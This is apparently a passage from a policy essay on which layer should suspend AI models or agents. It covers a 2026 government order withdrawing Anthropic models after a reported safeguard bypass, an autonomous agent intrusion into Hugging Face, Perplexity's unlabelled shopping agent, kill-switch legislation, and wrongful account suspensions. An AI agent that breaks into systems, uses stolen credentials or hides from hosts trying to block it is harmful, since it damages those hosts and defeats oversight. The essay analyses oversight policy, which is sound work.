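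The US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic stopped far more than its target. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on June 9. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the letter required a license before Anthropic could give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to two of its models, one of which was Fable 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a person close to the company quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). It could not check users' nationality in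 that time, so it withdrew both models from Americans too. Any agent that ran on Fable 5 had to switch to another model or stop.

The government gave several reasons:

- The letter expressed fear that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models, as reported in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).
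- An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards.
- The same official said that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and wanted the models locked down until it had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within weeks.

In July, the Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). Other departments had not reviewed it, and Kessler said they did not need to.

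Anthropic objected to the evidence and the procedure in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. It argued that recalling models over such findings would stop almost every company from releasing new ones. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

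Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tested, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is strong evidence that the bypass added little to what attackers could already do, although Anthropic stood to benefit from the result.

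The two sides also disagree about what happened before the release. The official said that the government had asked for a pause, but a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved it. Export specialists doubted that the department had the authority to act, because customers use the models remotely and nobody exports them. The government had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to allow its models to be used for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. All of this gave people reason to suspect that the order was a reprisal, though it doesn't prove that it was. Keeping the letter secret did little to reassure them.

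The government's best argument was that it needed to act quickly. If the bypass had been as dangerous as officials feared, waiting for a new safeguard would have given foreign intelligence services more than two weeks to use it. Anthropic could not turn on a narrower block on June 12 because it had not yet trained one.

By June 30 it had a filter that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the filter blocks a request, an older model answers instead. This suspends one kind of use and leaves the rest of the model available. The filter also blocks harmless requests about ordinary programming more often, but that is much less disruptive than losing the model.

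Access was also easier to restore selectively than to withdraw selectively. On June 26 the government could approve Mythos for a set of US organizations because Anthropic knew who its users were. Fable's users had to wait until July 1, after the government had lifted the controls.

A suspension that can't be limited to particular users or uses harms bystanders, so providers should develop ways to narrow it before an emergency. Filters for dangerous uses and verified lists of business customers would allow narrower suspensions and intrude less on privacy than checking the nationality of millions of people. A foreign spy could also get around a nationality check by borrowing an American's account.

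### Hugging Face and uninvited agents

In July, Hugging Face had no time to find out whose agents were attacking it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system carried out "end to end". The intruder reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the agents took tens of thousands of actions, so Hugging Face's use of AI for much of the detection and analysis probably helped.

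Hugging Face stopped the activity before OpenAI recognized the agents as its own. If Hugging Face had first needed to identify the operator or get its agreement, the attack could have continued for days. The case strongly supports letting a host act alone on its own systems. The risk of wrongful suspension was also small, because nobody has a right to use stolen credentials, whatever the explanation.

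Deciding what a host may do is harder when one of its customers has sent the agent. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it would not authorize the assistant. Perplexity then declined to give the assistant a label that would have let Amazon recognize and block it, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

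Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In March 2026, a judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems, but an appeals court put the order on hold and then threw it out on August 4.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity under the federal anti-hacking law because the customer, rather than Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. The result depended partly on the assistant's design, which routed its communications with Amazon through the customer's own computer. The court left open other claims, such as breach of Amazon's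 terms of service.

The ruling left Amazon free to try to block the assistant, but a host can only block an agent it can recognize. A good compromise would be for agents to identify themselves and for hosts to publish their reasons for blocking an agent that a customer has authorized. Otherwise, agents have a reason to hide, and hosts can shut out competitors while claiming to protect customers.

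### What the law says

The European Union's AI Act gives some of this responsibility to the organization that uses an AI system. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. Perez points out that rules like this rarely specify who may press the button, when, or who is responsible if nobody does.

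Article 26(5) requires an organization to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the supplier and the regulator without undue delay. On a shared platform, that organization will often be the tenant. The tenant must act without waiting for the host to agree, but its duty covers only its own use, so other tenants may keep running the same system. An agent that checks links on a wiki would not normally count as high-risk.

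The United States has no comparable law, but the proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the decision to the top layer. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. As Lieu's office explained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions for a system that could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

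The bill would also require developers to report incidents and preserve evidence (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). It would cover AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026).

Lieu uses the June order to argue for the bill. He writes that the government had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument" and had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. MacKenzie writes in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* that the advocacy group ARI endorsed the bill as a sensible way to keep people in control.

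The bill would be an improvement on a private letter under export law. But its milder options, such as slowing a model down, would still affect everyone who uses the model, not only the target. The Secretary would have to consult two other officials but could go ahead even if both objected, so a political appointee could act unilaterally. The bill would also do little about agents that run on freely available models on people's own computers.

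The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted companies to be required to report agent attacks publicly but did not go as far as supporting the bill. Hugging Face might have gained more from a report naming the operator than from a shutdown order.

Lieu said on August 6 that Congress needed to pass the bill this year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Perez notes that Congress had not enacted any federal system for stopping AI by early October. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass it.

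### When the model provider gets it wrong

A model provider can stop an agent on every site at once by cutting off its operator's access. That would be very useful to a volunteer project that doesn't know who operates a problem agent, but the provider can also cut off a legitimate business this way.

On April 17, 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Belo's staff lost the tools and past conversations they used for daily work. Anthropic cited a breach of its usage policy in an email but did not specify the rule or what Belo had done, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). Belo could appeal only through an online form.

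Pato Molina of the fintech firm Belo complained publicly about the suspension of its Claude accounts, and the firm regained access after about 15 hours. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO, And Issues Warning* reports that the suspension was a false positive. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) attributes it to automated safeguards.

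Fifteen hours is quick compared with the 65 days Appeals Centre Europe took on average, but it is unclear whether the form or the bad publicity got Belo its accounts back. Other customers told Molina they had been using the form for months without success. Their complaints are unverified, and some bans may have been justified, but a company without an audience has reason to worry that the form alone won't work.

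The suspension was also too broad. Even if one employee had broken a rule, Anthropic could have suspended that person's account first, unless the evidence pointed to the whole company. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeal* lists repeated policy violations, breaches of its terms and unsupported locations as grounds for a ban. Those categories are too general to tell a customer what to correct. A provider can usually name the rule, the account and the date without revealing how it detects abuse.

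Providers have commercial motives too. In early April, Anthropic stopped letting customers run outside agent programs, such as OpenClaw, the software behind TomWikiAssist, on flat-rate subscriptions. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) explains that agents running all day used far more computing power than a $20 monthly subscription was meant to cover. Customers could still run the same agents if they paid by usage. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said the company was giving priority to customers who used its own products and its paid programming interface.

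This was a price change, and a reasonable one if capacity was short, but it stopped any agent whose owner could not afford the new price, just as a suspension would have. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had meanwhile joined Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. When Anthropic suspended his account over "suspicious" activity, some people suspected that it was deliberately banning a rival. Anthropic restored the account within hours of a widely shared complaint, and one of its engineers said that the company had never banned anyone for using OpenClaw, according to dev.ua's *Anthropic temporarily bans OpenClaw creator from accessing Claude*. There is no good evidence for the suspicion, but a specific explanation at the time would have made it easier to dismiss.

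Providers should therefore give notice of decisions about price and capacity, and keep those decisions separate from suspensions for harm. A business can also protect itself by arranging a second provider. The operator of a harmful agent can do the same, so a provider's suspension is least reliable against the operators who most expect to be suspended.

### Should the narrowest layer act first?

Since every layer can act alone, they need a rule about which goes first. A sensible rule is that the layer that can stop the harm in time while affecting the fewest other people should act. If the charity's email agent starts sending rude replies, its administrator should disable it, and nobody needs to withdraw the model.

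A higher layer can sometimes make a narrower stop than a lower one, if its controls are precise enough. A tenant's hold may stop a hundred agents, while the host could stop just one. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios.

The rule also fails if the narrowest layer is part of the problem. A user who told an agent to send spam will not suspend it, and an operator who has lost control of an account may not be able to. In either case, the next layer should act without waiting for the narrower one.

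In other cases, the host has to decide how long to wait for the tenant to act. Suppose a charity's agent does 10 units of harm an hour. The charity's administrator could stop just the agent, but the host would have to suspend the whole account, which would do 12 units of harm to everyone else using it. The administrator has a 70% chance of being at work, with an average response time of half an hour, and a 30% chance of being asleep, with an average of eight hours. In both cases, response times follow the same pattern as in the earlier examples.

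At first, the administrator has about a 2.4% chance of responding in the next minute. Waiting that minute saves an average of 2.4% × 12 = 0.29 units and loses 10 ÷ 60 = 0.17, so the host should wait. The longer the silence lasts, the more likely it is that the administrator is asleep. After 43 minutes, the chance that the administrator is at work has fallen from 70% to 38%, and waiting another minute loses as much as it saves, so the host should suspend the account.

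If the agent did twice as much harm, the host should not wait. The same is true if the host can suspend only the agent, without harming anyone else. Suspending only the agent is therefore faster as well as fairer, because the host has less reason to hesitate.

A platform can't calculate this during an emergency, but it can set deadlines in advance for different kinds of agent. OpenAI now sets a similar deadline for its own agents. When monitoring raises an alarm, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The company says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

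Sometimes only a broad suspension will work, because nobody can yet tell which agent is responsible. Whoever orders it should narrow it as the evidence improves. If the host suspends the charity's whole account at 14:00 and identifies the faulty agent at 14:20, it should restore everything else immediately, without waiting for the charity to repair that agent.
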